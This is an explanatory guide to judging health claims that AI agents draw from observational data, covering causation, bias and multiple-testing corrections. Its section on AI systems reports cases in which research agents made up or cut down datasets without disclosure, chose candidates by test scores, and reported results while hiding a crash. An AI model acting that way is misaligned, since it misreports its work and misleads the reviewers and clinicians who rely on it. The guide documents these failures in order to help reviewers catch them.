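# How to vet scientific claims that AI draws from observational data

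## What an association in observational data can and cannot show

Observational data record what people did and what happened to them in settings where no researcher assigned a treatment. Most are in hospital files, insurance claims, health surveys, disease registries and biobanks (large collections of volunteers' health records and biological samples). An association is a pattern in such data in which two things occur together more or less often than they would if they were unrelated. Medicine has learned a great deal from associations, above all that smoking is harmful, but some have been misleading. For years, researchers credited hormone therapy with preventing heart disease, and vitamins with preventing several illnesses, until randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, contradicted them.

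AI systems now search these records, test what they find, and write up the results as scientific claims. How much to believe a claim depends first on what kind of claim it is.

### Description, prediction and cause

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides work with data into description, prediction and causal inference. The supposed effect of coffee on atrial fibrillation (a common irregular heartbeat) can illustrate all three.

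A descriptive claim summarizes a feature of the world. *Coffee and pancreatic cancer risk among never‐smokers* (Zhou, Kuan and colleagues, 2018) found that British women of about sixty who had never smoked drank 2.1 cups of coffee a day on average, and that 12% of them drank none on a typical day. To trust such figures, a reader needs a sample that resembles the population and a question that people can answer accurately, but doesn't need to know how coffee affects anyone.

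Prediction uses some facts about people to estimate others. Kotit (2023), in *Long-term outcomes from the UK Biobank on the impact of coffee*, summarizes a study of 449,563 British volunteers who had no heart disease when they joined. Over a median of 12.5 years, those who drank four or five cups of ground coffee a day developed irregular heartbeats at 0.83 times the rate of non-drinkers. An insurer could use that number whether coffee protects the heart or is just more common among people with healthy hearts. A prediction needs to be accurate for people whose data were not used to build it, and anyone with new data can measure that. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* distinguishes between asking whether a single factor predicts an outcome and building a model that estimates one person's risk from many factors. The coffee result is the first kind,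 and on its own it would predict very little about any individual.

A causal claim is about what would happen to the same people under a different course of action. Nobody can watch the same person both drink coffee and abstain for the same six months, so the evidence has to come from a fair comparison between people. *Caffeinated Coffee Consumption or Abstinence to Reduce Atrial Fibrillation* (Wong, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison, a trial known as DECAF. It enrolled 200 coffee drinkers with atrial fibrillation whose doctors planned to restore a normal rhythm with an electric shock. Half were randomly assigned to keep drinking at least a cup a day, and half to give up coffee and all other caffeine. Within six months, the irregular rhythm had come back in 47% of the drinkers and 64% of the abstainers. This is evidence that continuing to drink coffee, rather than quitting,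 lowered the risk of recurrence for people like these, but not that people who don't drink coffee should start.

Most trouble comes from mistaking one of these claims for another. A model may correctly find that a past hospital stay predicts death from heart failure, but, as Hernán and colleagues remark, nobody would suggest keeping patients out of hospital to save them. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, notes that very few observational studies in that field state which kind of question they address. A reader can usually tell from the recommendation. If a paper advises anyone to do something differently, it needs a causal claim, whatever verb it uses.

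### Reading the numbers

The DECAF result includes the four statistics that appear in nearly every such paper. The simplest is the relative risk, which here is 47% divided by 64%, or 0.73, so relapse was about a quarter less common among the coffee drinkers. A relative risk of 1 means no difference.

Wong and colleagues instead reported a hazard ratio of 0.61. A hazard is the rate at which people who have not yet relapsed do so at a given moment, and the hazard ratio compares that rate between groups. It is close to the ratio of the shares who relapsed when relapse is rare, but differs more when relapse is common, as it is here. If the hazard ratio stays constant, the share of coffee drinkers still free of relapse should equal the abstainers' share raised to the power of 0.61. The abstainers' share was 0.36, and 0.36 to the power 0.61 is 0.54, which implies that 46% of the drinkers relapsed,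 close to the observed 47%. So "a 39% lower hazard" and "27% fewer people relapsed" describe the same finding, and press releases tend to use the larger number.

The p-value was 0.01. If coffee made no difference, random assignment alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one in a hundred such trials. The p-value is not the probability that the finding is false, which also depends on how plausible the idea was beforehand.

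The 95% confidence interval, 0.42 to 0.89, is the range of hazard ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. This interval runs from a very large benefit to a modest one. With only 200 patients, the trial could not estimate the benefit more precisely.

The p-value and the interval account only for chance. The UK Biobank estimate of 0.83 has a narrower interval (0.76 to 0.91) and a far smaller p-value (below 0.0001) than DECAF's because the cohort was about two thousand times larger. But it is still weaker evidence about cause than DECAF's, since a larger dataset makes an estimate more precise even when the comparison behind it is unfair.

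### Why two things go together when neither causes the other

*Coffee and Cancer of the Pancreas* (MacMahon, Yen and colleagues, 1981) compared patients with pancreatic cancer to other hospital patients. People who drank up to two cups of coffee a day had 1.8 times the risk of non-drinkers, and those who drank three or more had 2.7 times the risk. MacMahon and colleagues wrote that if the link was causal, coffee might account for a substantial proportion of American cases. Later evidence points to no link. Zhou and colleagues pooled four cohorts of people who had never smoked and found a relative risk of 1.00 (0.86 to 1.17).

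Chance seems an unlikely explanation for the original result if it came from a single comparison, since the interval around 2.7 ran from 1.6 to 4.7. Chance becomes a much better explanation when somebody has made hundreds of comparisons and published the striking one. It is also the natural explanation for small differences based on few cases. In the cohort that Zhou and colleagues followed, the heaviest coffee drinkers had a relative risk of 0.87, but that estimate came from 68 cancers, and its interval (0.64 to 1.18) is consistent with either benefit or harm.

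Confounding occurs when a shared cause of the supposed treatment and the outcome makes them go together. Smoking was the obvious alternative explanation in 1981, and it remains the standard example of a confounder. Smokers drink more coffee. In the Million Women Study, the British cohort behind the 2018 paper, 26% of women who drank five or more cups a day smoked, against 11% of those who drank none. Smoking also causes cancer, so coffee drinkers will have more cancer even if coffee is harmless. Analysts usually adjust for smoking by comparing smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers, then combining the results.

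Studies of coffee and lung cancer show what adjustment can do and where it falls short. *A systematic review and dose–response meta-analysis of prospective cohort studies* combined 14 cohorts and found 1.28 times the risk of lung cancer in coffee drinkers. *Association of coffee and tea consumption with the risk of lung cancer* (Zheng, Suo and colleagues, 2026) used UK Biobank and found a hazard ratio of 1.39 for people who drank four or more cups a day. Adjusting for age and sex reduced it to 1.24, and adding smoking, education, weight and other factors reduced it to 1.03, removing nearly all of the excess. Yet the same analysis found 23% to 28% less lung cancer in people who drank half a cup to three cups than in non-drinkers, which is hard to reconcile with the pooled cohorts and even harder to believe as an effect of coffee. The paper's table of participants is another reason for caution.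 It lists 0.1% of them as White and 57% as current smokers, which cannot be true of UK Biobank, so somebody seems to have swapped the labels. The error may not affect the estimates, but Zheng, Suo and colleagues and their reviewers missed it.

Analysts can adjust only for what the dataset records. The category "current smoker" groups people who smoke five cigarettes a day with people who smoke forty. If the forty-a-day smokers also drink the most coffee, some confounding remains after adjusting for smoking. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding smokers.

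Adjusting for cigarettes did not change the association MacMahon and colleagues found between coffee and cancer. Jeff Martin, in the teaching page *Example: Selection Bias*, finds a fault in the comparison group. Many of the comparison patients were seeing gastroenterologists, whose patients often have stomach complaints and have probably been advised to give up coffee. The investigators also excluded patients with diseases linked to smoking or alcohol, who tend to be coffee drinkers. Both choices filled the comparison group with people who drank unusually little coffee, so the cancer patients seemed to drink a lot. This is selection bias, in which the way people enter a study produces the pattern. When later investigators found comparison subjects by dialing random telephone numbers, the odds ratio (a close relative of the relative risk) was about 1.4, roughly half the original and compatible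 with chance.

In reverse causation, the illness changes the habit. People with high blood pressure, angina or an irregular heartbeat drink less caffeinated coffee than others do, presumably because it makes them feel worse. Non-drinkers therefore include more people with heart trouble, which makes coffee drinkers look healthier by comparison. This may explain part of the apparent benefit behind the 0.83 in UK Biobank, even though the investigators excluded people with known heart disease, since palpitations can put a person off coffee years before a diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues guarded against reverse causation by excluding 49,769 women who had changed their diet because of illness. They also compared results from the first five years of follow-up with those from later years and found no significant difference.

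Measurement error is widespread. Cups vary in size, and habits change. Women who reported drinking five or more cups of coffee averaged 6.1 at the start and 5.1 about four years later. Random error of this sort usually pulls the estimated ratio toward 1, which means no association, and hides real effects. Error that differs between sick and healthy people can create an association where none exists. In the early pancreatic studies, patients were interviewed after diagnosis, when someone looking for a cause may remember more coffee than a healthy person would.

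### What randomization removes

A confounder has to influence both who gets the treatment and who gets the outcome. Randomization removes the first influence. In DECAF, chance alone decided who was assigned to keep drinking coffee, and the random draw could not affect the heart in any other way. Smokers, worriers, and people with harmful genes that no one has yet identified were all as likely to land in one group as the other. With 100 people in each group, the groups will still differ somewhat by luck, and the p-value and confidence interval measure how much luck could matter. Those statistics therefore address the main remaining doubt about whether the groups in a trial were comparable, but they don't address confounding, which is the larger doubt in a cohort study.

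In a randomized experiment, as Hernán and colleagues point out, the investigator does not need to know the confounders. Without randomization, someone has to supply that knowledge, and mistakes in it cannot be corrected from the data. Their example is maternal smoking and infant death. Birthweight is strongly associated with both, but adjusting for it is misleading because smoking lowers birthweight. The adjustment makes smoking seem to protect small babies, because those whose mothers did not smoke are often small for a more dangerous reason. A program that chose variables by the strength of their associations would make this error. A modern language model may well avoid it, because its training text includes epidemiology textbooks, but its causal knowledge also comes from outside the dataset and cannot be confirmed from it.

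Randomization protects the comparison at assignment but doesn't guarantee that it stays sound afterwards. According to CRTonline, one of the DECAF investigators acknowledged that participants knew which group they were in and reported their own caffeine intake, and that only 69% of the group assigned to abstain drank no coffee at all. A trial also doesn't answer related questions. *Coffee and the Risk of Atrial Fibrillation* describes an earlier trial that had 100 healthy volunteers drink coffee or avoid it and counted their premature heartbeats. There were 58 a day with coffee and 52 without, a difference well within chance. That trial used different people and a different outcome, so it neither supports nor contradicts DECAF.

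### What AI systems do with such data

In *HLER*, Zhu and Wang (2026) built a chain of AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out steps with software tools. One agent lists the variables in a dataset and another computes summary statistics and correlations. Others propose research questions, fit the statistical models, write the manuscript and review it. A person picks the question and approves the final paper. Zhu and Wang ran the system 14 times on three datasets, including UK Biobank, and 12 runs produced a reviewed manuscript. The average cost was $0.80 to $1.50 a run. They judged 87% of the proposed questions feasible, meaning that the variables existed and the methods fitted the data, but a feasible question can still lead to a false finding. Since the agent that proposes questions sees the correlations first, it can also propose relationships that already seem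 to appear in the data. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich removes most of the human involvement.

*Fisher-R1* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents made subtle errors even when the task was a well-defined hypothesis test. Better models will make fewer such errors, but the flexibility of the analysis is harder to fix. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find that vitamin D goes with less depression and the other to find no link. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first reported a drop of 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second reported an effect near zero (p = 0.855). Fa and Culjak call the results conflicting, which is a little too strong. On a common scale, the second agent's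 interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect the first agent found, but a paper that led with its p-value would have read as a refutation.

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted 23,005 papers in 2025 that drew on nine widely used health datasets. This was three times the number in 2022 and 11,577 more than expected from the earlier trend. They attribute part of the increase to AI-assisted, formulaic production because of its timing and because the titles have become more alike. That evidence is indirect, so the explanation is less certain than the count.

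Testing has not sped up. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, which builds such agents, argues that they make ideas abundant and easy to produce, while "refutations remain physical and institutional" and therefore slow. The essay is mostly about laboratories, where cells take time to grow. Claims about health take longer to test. The DECAF trial enrolled its first patient in November 2021 and finished follow-up in June 2025, to answer one question by following 200 people for six months each. By comparison, Zhu and Wang's 14 runs cost around twenty dollars at most.

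Mathematics partly avoids this bottleneck. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can then check every step, so checking the proof takes little more effort than proposing the conjecture. Fa and Culjak make the same point about software, where a program either passes its tests or fails them. Analyzing existing records can't settle claims about coffee this way, because the records don't show what these people would have done under the other treatment. Agents can still make the intermediate checks cheaper. Fa and Culjak want every AI-assisted claim to come with the best attempt to refute it, which is reasonable when an attempt costs a dollar.

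A reviewer first establishes what the authors claim and how the AI system produced the claim, then counts the hypotheses the system tried. Next, the reviewer writes down the randomized trial that would answer the question, checks how closely the analysis matches it, and looks for confounding that adjustment missed. After other analysts re-run the work, the reviewer sets an analysis plan and then tests the claim on data that no one has used. Finally, the reviewer decides whether the claim needs a randomized trial and how far to rely on it in the meantime.

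## Establishing what is claimed and how the AI produced it

Before looking at any statistics, a reviewer should write the claim in one sentence, including the people studied, the exposure, the outcome and the size of the difference. The reviewer should also specify whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal, then work out where each part came from. An AI-written paper mixes results the system computed, facts it took from earlier papers, and interpretation that joins them, and these are not equally reliable.

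Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, measured how often an AI system's statements hold up, depending on how it produced them. The system, Kosmos from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours, and links every statement in its reports to the code or paper behind it. The team extracted 102 statements from three reports and asked outside scientists to check each one by their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or citations Kosmos had used. The scientists upheld 85.5% of the statements that came from data analysis, 82.1% of those that came from the literature, and 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together, for 79.4% overall.

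These percentages correspond to 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. Because only 19 statements were interpretive, the last figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 77%. Newer models may also do better. Still, the interpretive statements were the weakest, and statements of this kind usually end up in the abstract.

### What to ask for

An AI analyst (a system that chooses, codes, runs and reports an analysis largely by itself) can be easier to audit than a person. People rarely write down every model they abandoned, but agent software usually saves each instruction, program and output. The requests below therefore take the authors little work.

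| Ask for | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The version of the dataset and the query that extracted it | Missing records, or a file that nobody else can obtain |
| All prompts | Who chose the question, and whether someone asked for a particular answer |
| The model's name, version and training cutoff | Whether the model could have learned the published answer in training |
| The code | Wrong inclusion rules, variables or units |
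| The full execution log | Crashes, invented data, and numbers that differ from those in the paper |
| Every discarded run | Results that the system obtained and left out |
| A record of the papers the system searched and read | Whether a "new" finding was already in front of it |

One reason to ask for the query is that AI agents can retrieve the wrong data. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes a test in which researchers asked several AI agents to fetch sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the researchers gave the agents a conventional program that retrieves the data the same way every time.

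A prompt can influence an AI's choices even when it doesn't ask for a particular answer. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. They asked the systems to pick four of twenty datasets on which to test a method. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, whatever the order of the list. When the prompt included the best scores that others had supposedly reached, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices were easy datasets, compared with 18% when it did not. A list of candidate outcomes in a prompt could influence a health analysis in the same way.

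### Data that the system made up

Luo and colleagues ran these experiments on a puzzle they invented, so that it could not have appeared in any system's training data. Each item was a string of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether the string was acceptable. To catch cheating, they randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data, so a method that did not cheat should score at most about 80% or 70%.

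Each system did 20 runs. In one, Agent Laboratory used only part of the data and scored 71%, just above the ceiling of 70%. In another, it generated its own dataset, and the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping. Neither paper disclosed the change. In five runs, The AI Scientist v2 cut down the supplied data or made up new data, and it scored 100% in three of them. Its papers sometimes did not mention the change. Luo and colleagues found no run in which either system trained on the test data. They blame the changes to the data on internal scoring that favors quick, high-performing solutions.

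A reviewer has to check the log for fabrication, because real health data have no known ceiling that would expose it. The simplest check is to compare the number of rows the program loaded with the known size of the dataset, which for UK Biobank is about half a million people. The reviewer should also search the code for commands that generate random data. Some have legitimate uses, but the researchers should be able to explain each one.

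The log also holds the runs that were left out of the paper. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate projects, ranked by their scores on the data used for building the models. They then swapped the test scores so that the top-ranked candidate appeared to do worst on the test and the bottom-ranked one best. Test scores are supposed to play no part in choosing a candidate. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the bottom-ranked candidate before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory went from 1% to 10%, and with either system, a reader of the final paper would see only the chosen candidate.

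### Errors that the paper hides

The best-documented case with clinical data is *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the records of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for wet macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. A published analysis with public code already existed, so they could compare every step against it. In nine of the 27 runs, they asked the agent only for research questions. In another nine, they gave it the aims and let it write and carry out its own plan. In the last nine, they gave it a finished plan to carry out. Of the 18 runs that included an analysis, 17 ran to completion.

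One outcome was the time an eye took to reach good vision, defined as reading at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The published analysis included 5,978 eyes. Seven of the nine runs in which the agent wrote the plan included 5,794, typically because the code dropped eyes that fell exactly on a cutoff. The main result did not reveal the error, because the median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years either way. The same mistake appeared in separate sessions, so repeating the run would not have exposed it.

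Five runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 for starting vision, while the published figure was 1.434. Both are correct, because the first is for each extra letter the eye could read at the start and the second is for every five letters (1.075⁵ ≈ 1.436). A reader who missed the unit would think that starting vision barely mattered.

In another run, the agent's script crashed because it treated vision as a set of categories, although the agent's plan called for a continuous measure. The agent fixed the script, reran it and reported the new results without mentioning the crash. It reported a concordance (the share of pairs of eyes that the model ranks in the right order) of 0.700, compared with the published value of 0.749. The script that crashed could not have produced the 0.700.

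When Wu and colleagues compared the other summaries with the logs line by line, the numbers nearly always matched, but the verbal conclusions were less dependable. In one run, the agent reported that aflibercept, one of the injected drugs, significantly helped eyes reach good vision, and concluded that it was the better drug for this. The published analysis had found no such effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent may have invented the significance or read too much into a result.

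The most serious error came from a run that divided the eyes' follow-up into 83,088 intervals, compared with 35,949 in the published analysis. This raised the concordance to 0.867, which made the model look better. The run also reversed another result, and the agent confidently explained why eyes that started with better vision lost it sooner. A clinician might have doubted the explanation, but only the row count showed what had gone wrong.

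The finished plan solved the boundary problem in seven of the eight runs that completed. It also excluded the number of injections from the model and gave the reason, but all eight runs included it anyway. Four of the hazard ratios were within 0.005 of the published 1.434, and four were between 1.22 and 1.26. A plan fixed in advance therefore protects a study only if someone checks the code against it line by line.

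### Answers the model already knew

A model trained on a published study could repeat its results and present them as a new analysis. Wu and colleagues tested for this by questioning the model in new sessions with no files attached. It recited the published number of eyes, 5,978, and the published hazard ratio, 1.43, but could not name the dataset's variables or explain how the original code worked. Its analyses had produced different figures, such as 5,794 eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.329. A model copying from memory would have given the published figures, so in this case it was computing.

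This test takes little effort, and a reviewer can repeat it for any well-known dataset. It doesn't rule out a subtler influence, in which a model that has memorized the answer picks methods that lead to it. Wu and colleagues concede that memory may have affected the agent's choice of methods.

Mitchener and colleagues credit Kosmos with seven discoveries, one of which repeats a finding that was already in print. They state that Kosmos did not access the paper during the run. A reviewer can confirm this from the log, but the log cannot show whether the paper was in the underlying language model's training data, so the reviewer also needs to compare the paper's date with the model's training cutoff. If the paper came out before the cutoff, the agreement is weak evidence of an independent reproduction.

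### Having an AI read the log

Checking code line by line takes expert time, which Wu and colleagues describe as a tax on using these agents at all. Luo and colleagues tested whether an AI reviewer could do some of the work. They tested it on four faults: choosing flattering datasets, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and reporting only the best-scoring runs. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects from the two systems, half of which had the fault. The systems rarely or never committed some of these faults by themselves, so the researchers planted them by editing the code and logs.

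The reviewer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged 51% of the projects correctly when it had only the finished paper, which is no better than chance. When it also had the logs and code, it judged 74% correctly, catching 78% of the breaches and wrongly flagging 30% of the sound projects.

Half of the projects in the experiment were faulty. If only one submission in ten were faulty in practice, then out of 100 submissions this reviewer would flag about 8 of the 10 faulty ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in four would be right. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Stronger models should do better, but a flag is best treated as a reason for a person to open the log.

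### Whether the finding is new

A claim can be correct but already known, so novelty needs its own check. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* that Claude agents had made a discovery in DNA databases "with only high-level direction from our scientists." The agents had searched 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search ran for 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions without human input, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and ended with 19 reports for people to review.

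The discovery was an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anyone with the sequence can quickly confirm this part of the claim by counting the repeats. The AI's transcripts also support the account of how it made the discovery. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that they show Claude noticing the repeats while reading the raw DNA.

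The system's function was unknown. Anthropic's scientists found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs, but they had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it worked on those RNAs. "CRISPR-like" therefore describes how the genes are arranged, though a reader could easily mistake it for a claim about what they do.

Novelty was the hardest part to check. The agent had searched the literature before filing its report, but such a search finds only published work. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic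 suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times.

The transcripts can settle only part of this dispute. They can show what people typed during the search and what the agents did next, but not why the team picked reverse transcriptases, because someone made that choice before the first session. They also can't show what went into Claude's training, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account. If both sides are right, two groups reached the same result independently, which makes it more credible but less new.

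For a claim drawn from health records, the reviewer can search preprints and study registries as well as journals. Some data holders, including UK Biobank, also publish summaries of the projects they have approved, which may reveal a team already working on the question. The reviewer can also ask a researcher who knows the dataset well.

### What a clean log leaves open

A program can run without error and still return the wrong answer. In *CAUSALVERIFY*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built 100 synthetic datasets, computed a reference estimate of the causal effect in each, and had seven models write code to estimate it. Of the 700 programs, 426 ran. Of those, 66 (15.5%) failed, 40 because their estimate was more than 50% away from the reference and 26 because they gave no usable estimate. The 50% margin is generous, and a 10% margin would have raised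 the failure rate to 27.2%. Once its code ran, Anthropic's Sonnet passed 98% of the time, while the weakest model passed 22%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how the choice of design affects results. Nine models read descriptions of 23 real studies, committed to a design for each before seeing any data, and then analyzed synthetic data with the same structure. The models recovered both the estimate and its standard error (a measure of its precision) in 15.0% of attempts. When the researchers replaced the models' designs with a reference design and its detailed conventions, the figure rose to 51.5%. The design was therefore a large part of the problem, but nearly half of the attempts failed even with the reference design. In an earlier trial of the method, models from two companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of the reference value of 1.428, so two AI systems that agree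 can both be wrong.

More checking inside the system helps to a limited extent. In *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines*, Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach (2026) built a system that tests its own code on synthetic data with planted flaws before analyzing the real data. On 33 benchmark questions, this didn't consistently bring the estimates closer to the benchmark answers. It did make the system more likely to report a problem or withdraw a causal interpretation instead of silently returning a number, and such a warning is more useful to a reviewer than a confident estimate.

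Matching a published answer doesn't guarantee that an analysis is sound, either. After the eye study, Wu and colleagues tested the published model and found that it violated its assumption that hazard ratios stay constant over time. It also treated two eyes of the same patient as unrelated. The agents had reproduced both faults. None had tested the assumption unprompted, though 17 of 18 runs carried out diagnostic checks when asked.

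Sometimes the data cannot answer the question. In one run, Kosmos examined chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and found signs that cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. To rule out that cells were making new ones instead, it looked for correlations with the raw materials and found no strong ones. But the dataset recorded amounts at a single moment, and telling recycling from production requires knowing how fast each process runs. The code worked as intended, but Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion is not definitive.

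The claim about aflibercept has a similar weakness. Even if the agent's code had no mistakes, the agent would still have been comparing patients whose doctors had chosen different drugs, and in these records the choice of drug was tied to the year of treatment. The log records everything the agent did with the data, but not why the doctors chose each drug.

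## Counting how many hypotheses were tested

When there is no effect, a test with a significance threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive one time in twenty. An agent that tests one such hypothesis will probably get the right answer, but an agent that tests a thousand will get about fifty false positives. Any of the fifty could appear in a paper with a small p-value and a confidence interval that excludes 1, and look just like a real effect. A reviewer who has the execution log should therefore count the tests in it before giving the result any weight.

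### How likely a positive result is to be true

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) derives the probability that a claim is true after a positive test, called the positive predictive value. This probability depends on the share of tested hypotheses that are true (the prior probability), the chance that a test detects a real effect (its power), and the significance threshold.

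Suppose that an agent tests 10,000 hypotheses, 1% of which are true, with 80% power and a threshold of 0.05. Of the 100 true hypotheses, 80 test positive. Of the 9,900 false ones, 5% test positive, which is 495. The agent has 575 positive results, and only 80 of them, or 14%, are true. In general:

positive predictive value = (power × prior) / (power × prior + threshold × (1 − prior))

The total of 10,000 cancels out, so a large number of tests doesn't by itself make a finding less credible. The number matters because long searches are usually unselective. People argue for years about whether a hypothesis is worth funding a large trial to test, and one that gets funded may have an even chance of being true. An agent that pairs every variable in a dataset with every disease will test thousands of pairs that nobody had reason to think were related.

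This table shows the share of positive results that are true, with power held at 80%.

| Share of hypotheses that are true | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.005 | Threshold 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 64% | 95% | 99% |
| 1% | 14% | 62% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 14% | 62% |

A stricter threshold greatly reduces false positives, but keeping power at 80% takes about 70% more people at 0.005 and 2.4 times as many at 0.0005. With the same data, the agent's power at 0.005 falls to about 50%, so it finds 50 of the 100 true effects along with about 50 false ones.

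The 14% is an average over all positive results, strong and weak. Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that Ioannidis's model severely understated the evidence that studies can provide. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his formulas work with any significance threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. In the example, if all the true effects are equally easy to detect, about 59 true positives and 99 false ones have p-values below 0.01, so 37% of those results are true. Between 0.01 and 0.05, there are about 21 true positives and 396 false ones, so only 5% are true. Below 0.0001, more than 90% are true. A reviewer should not dismiss a result with a p-value of 0.00001 because the average is only 14%.

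Ioannidis also added a term for bias, the share of otherwise negative analyses that become positive findings because of flaws in design, analysis or reporting. If that share is 10%, the example yields 82 true positives and about 1,436 false ones, so the positive predictive value drops to 5%. Lowering the significance threshold to 0.005 raises that value only to 7%, even with power held at 80%. Corrections for multiple testing deal with chance, so an association produced by confounding can pass all of them.

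Repeating the test in a second, independent dataset does much more, as long as the two datasets don't share a bias. If the agent keeps only the hypotheses that test positive both times, 64 true ones and about 25 false ones remain, so 72% are true. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) makes this argument with genetics in mind. It cites a survey of 166 reported links between gene variants and common diseases, each studied at least three times, of which only six replicated consistently.

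### Correcting for a known number of tests

Suppose an agent tests ten foods for a link with one disease, and seven of the p-values are below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. The correction keeps the chance of even one false positive among the ten tests at 5% or less. Only two of the foods have p-values below the new threshold.

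Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false findings among all results declared positive. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times the false discovery rate the analyst will accept. For ten tests and a rate of 5%, the limits run from 0.005 to 0.050.
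3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Declare that result positive, together with every result that has a smaller p-value.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni (limit 0.005) | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Hochberg result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | positive | 0.005 | positive |
| 2 | 0.003 | positive | 0.010 | positive |
| 3 | 0.016 | negative | 0.015 | positive |
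| 4 | 0.019 | negative | 0.020 | positive |
| 5 | 0.024 | negative | 0.025 | positive |
| 6 | 0.038 | negative | 0.030 | negative |
| 7 | 0.046 | negative | 0.035 | negative |
| 8 | 0.21 | negative | 0.040 | negative |
| 9 | 0.48 | negative | 0.045 | negative |
| 10 | 0.83 | negative | 0.050 | negative |

Rank 5 is the highest rank that meets its limit, so the top five results are declared positive, including rank 3, which misses its own limit. This is reasonable because, with a cutoff of 0.024 for all ten tests, there would be 0.24 false positives on average even if none of the foods had any effect. That is just under 5% of the five results declared positive.

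The choice of correction procedure can decide whether a result counts as significant. Benjamini and Hochberg re-examined a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments on 15 outcomes in 421 heart attack patients. The difference in deaths had a p-value of 0.0095, which missed the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033. The difference passed under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, where the limit was 0.0133 because this was the fourth-smallest of the 15 p-values. For a search that produces leads for further study, Benjamini-Hochberg usually makes more sense, because a few false leads are acceptable as long as they don't outnumber the real ones.

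Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, but health variables tend to be correlated. For example, people who eat more vegetables also smoke less. A stricter version, Benjamini-Yekutieli, holds under any kind of dependence. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For ten tests the sum is 2.93, and only the top two foods would pass.

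### When an agent keeps testing

Both procedures need the total number of tests, and an agent working alone often has no fixed total. It tests a hypothesis, looks at the result and proposes another, and it may stop once it has something to report. If it reapplied Benjamini-Hochberg after every test, the limits would shrink as the total grew, and a finding it had already reported could stop qualifying.

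Online false discovery rate control solves this by treating the significance threshold as a budget. Each test spends part of the budget, each discovery adds to it, and the agent decides about each hypothesis before seeing the next one. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2015) introduced LORD, a widely used method. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) gives a worked example with a target of 5%, in which the budget starts at 0.005 and each discovery adds 0.045. The method spreads each amount over the tests that follow, giving the largest portions to the earliest of them.

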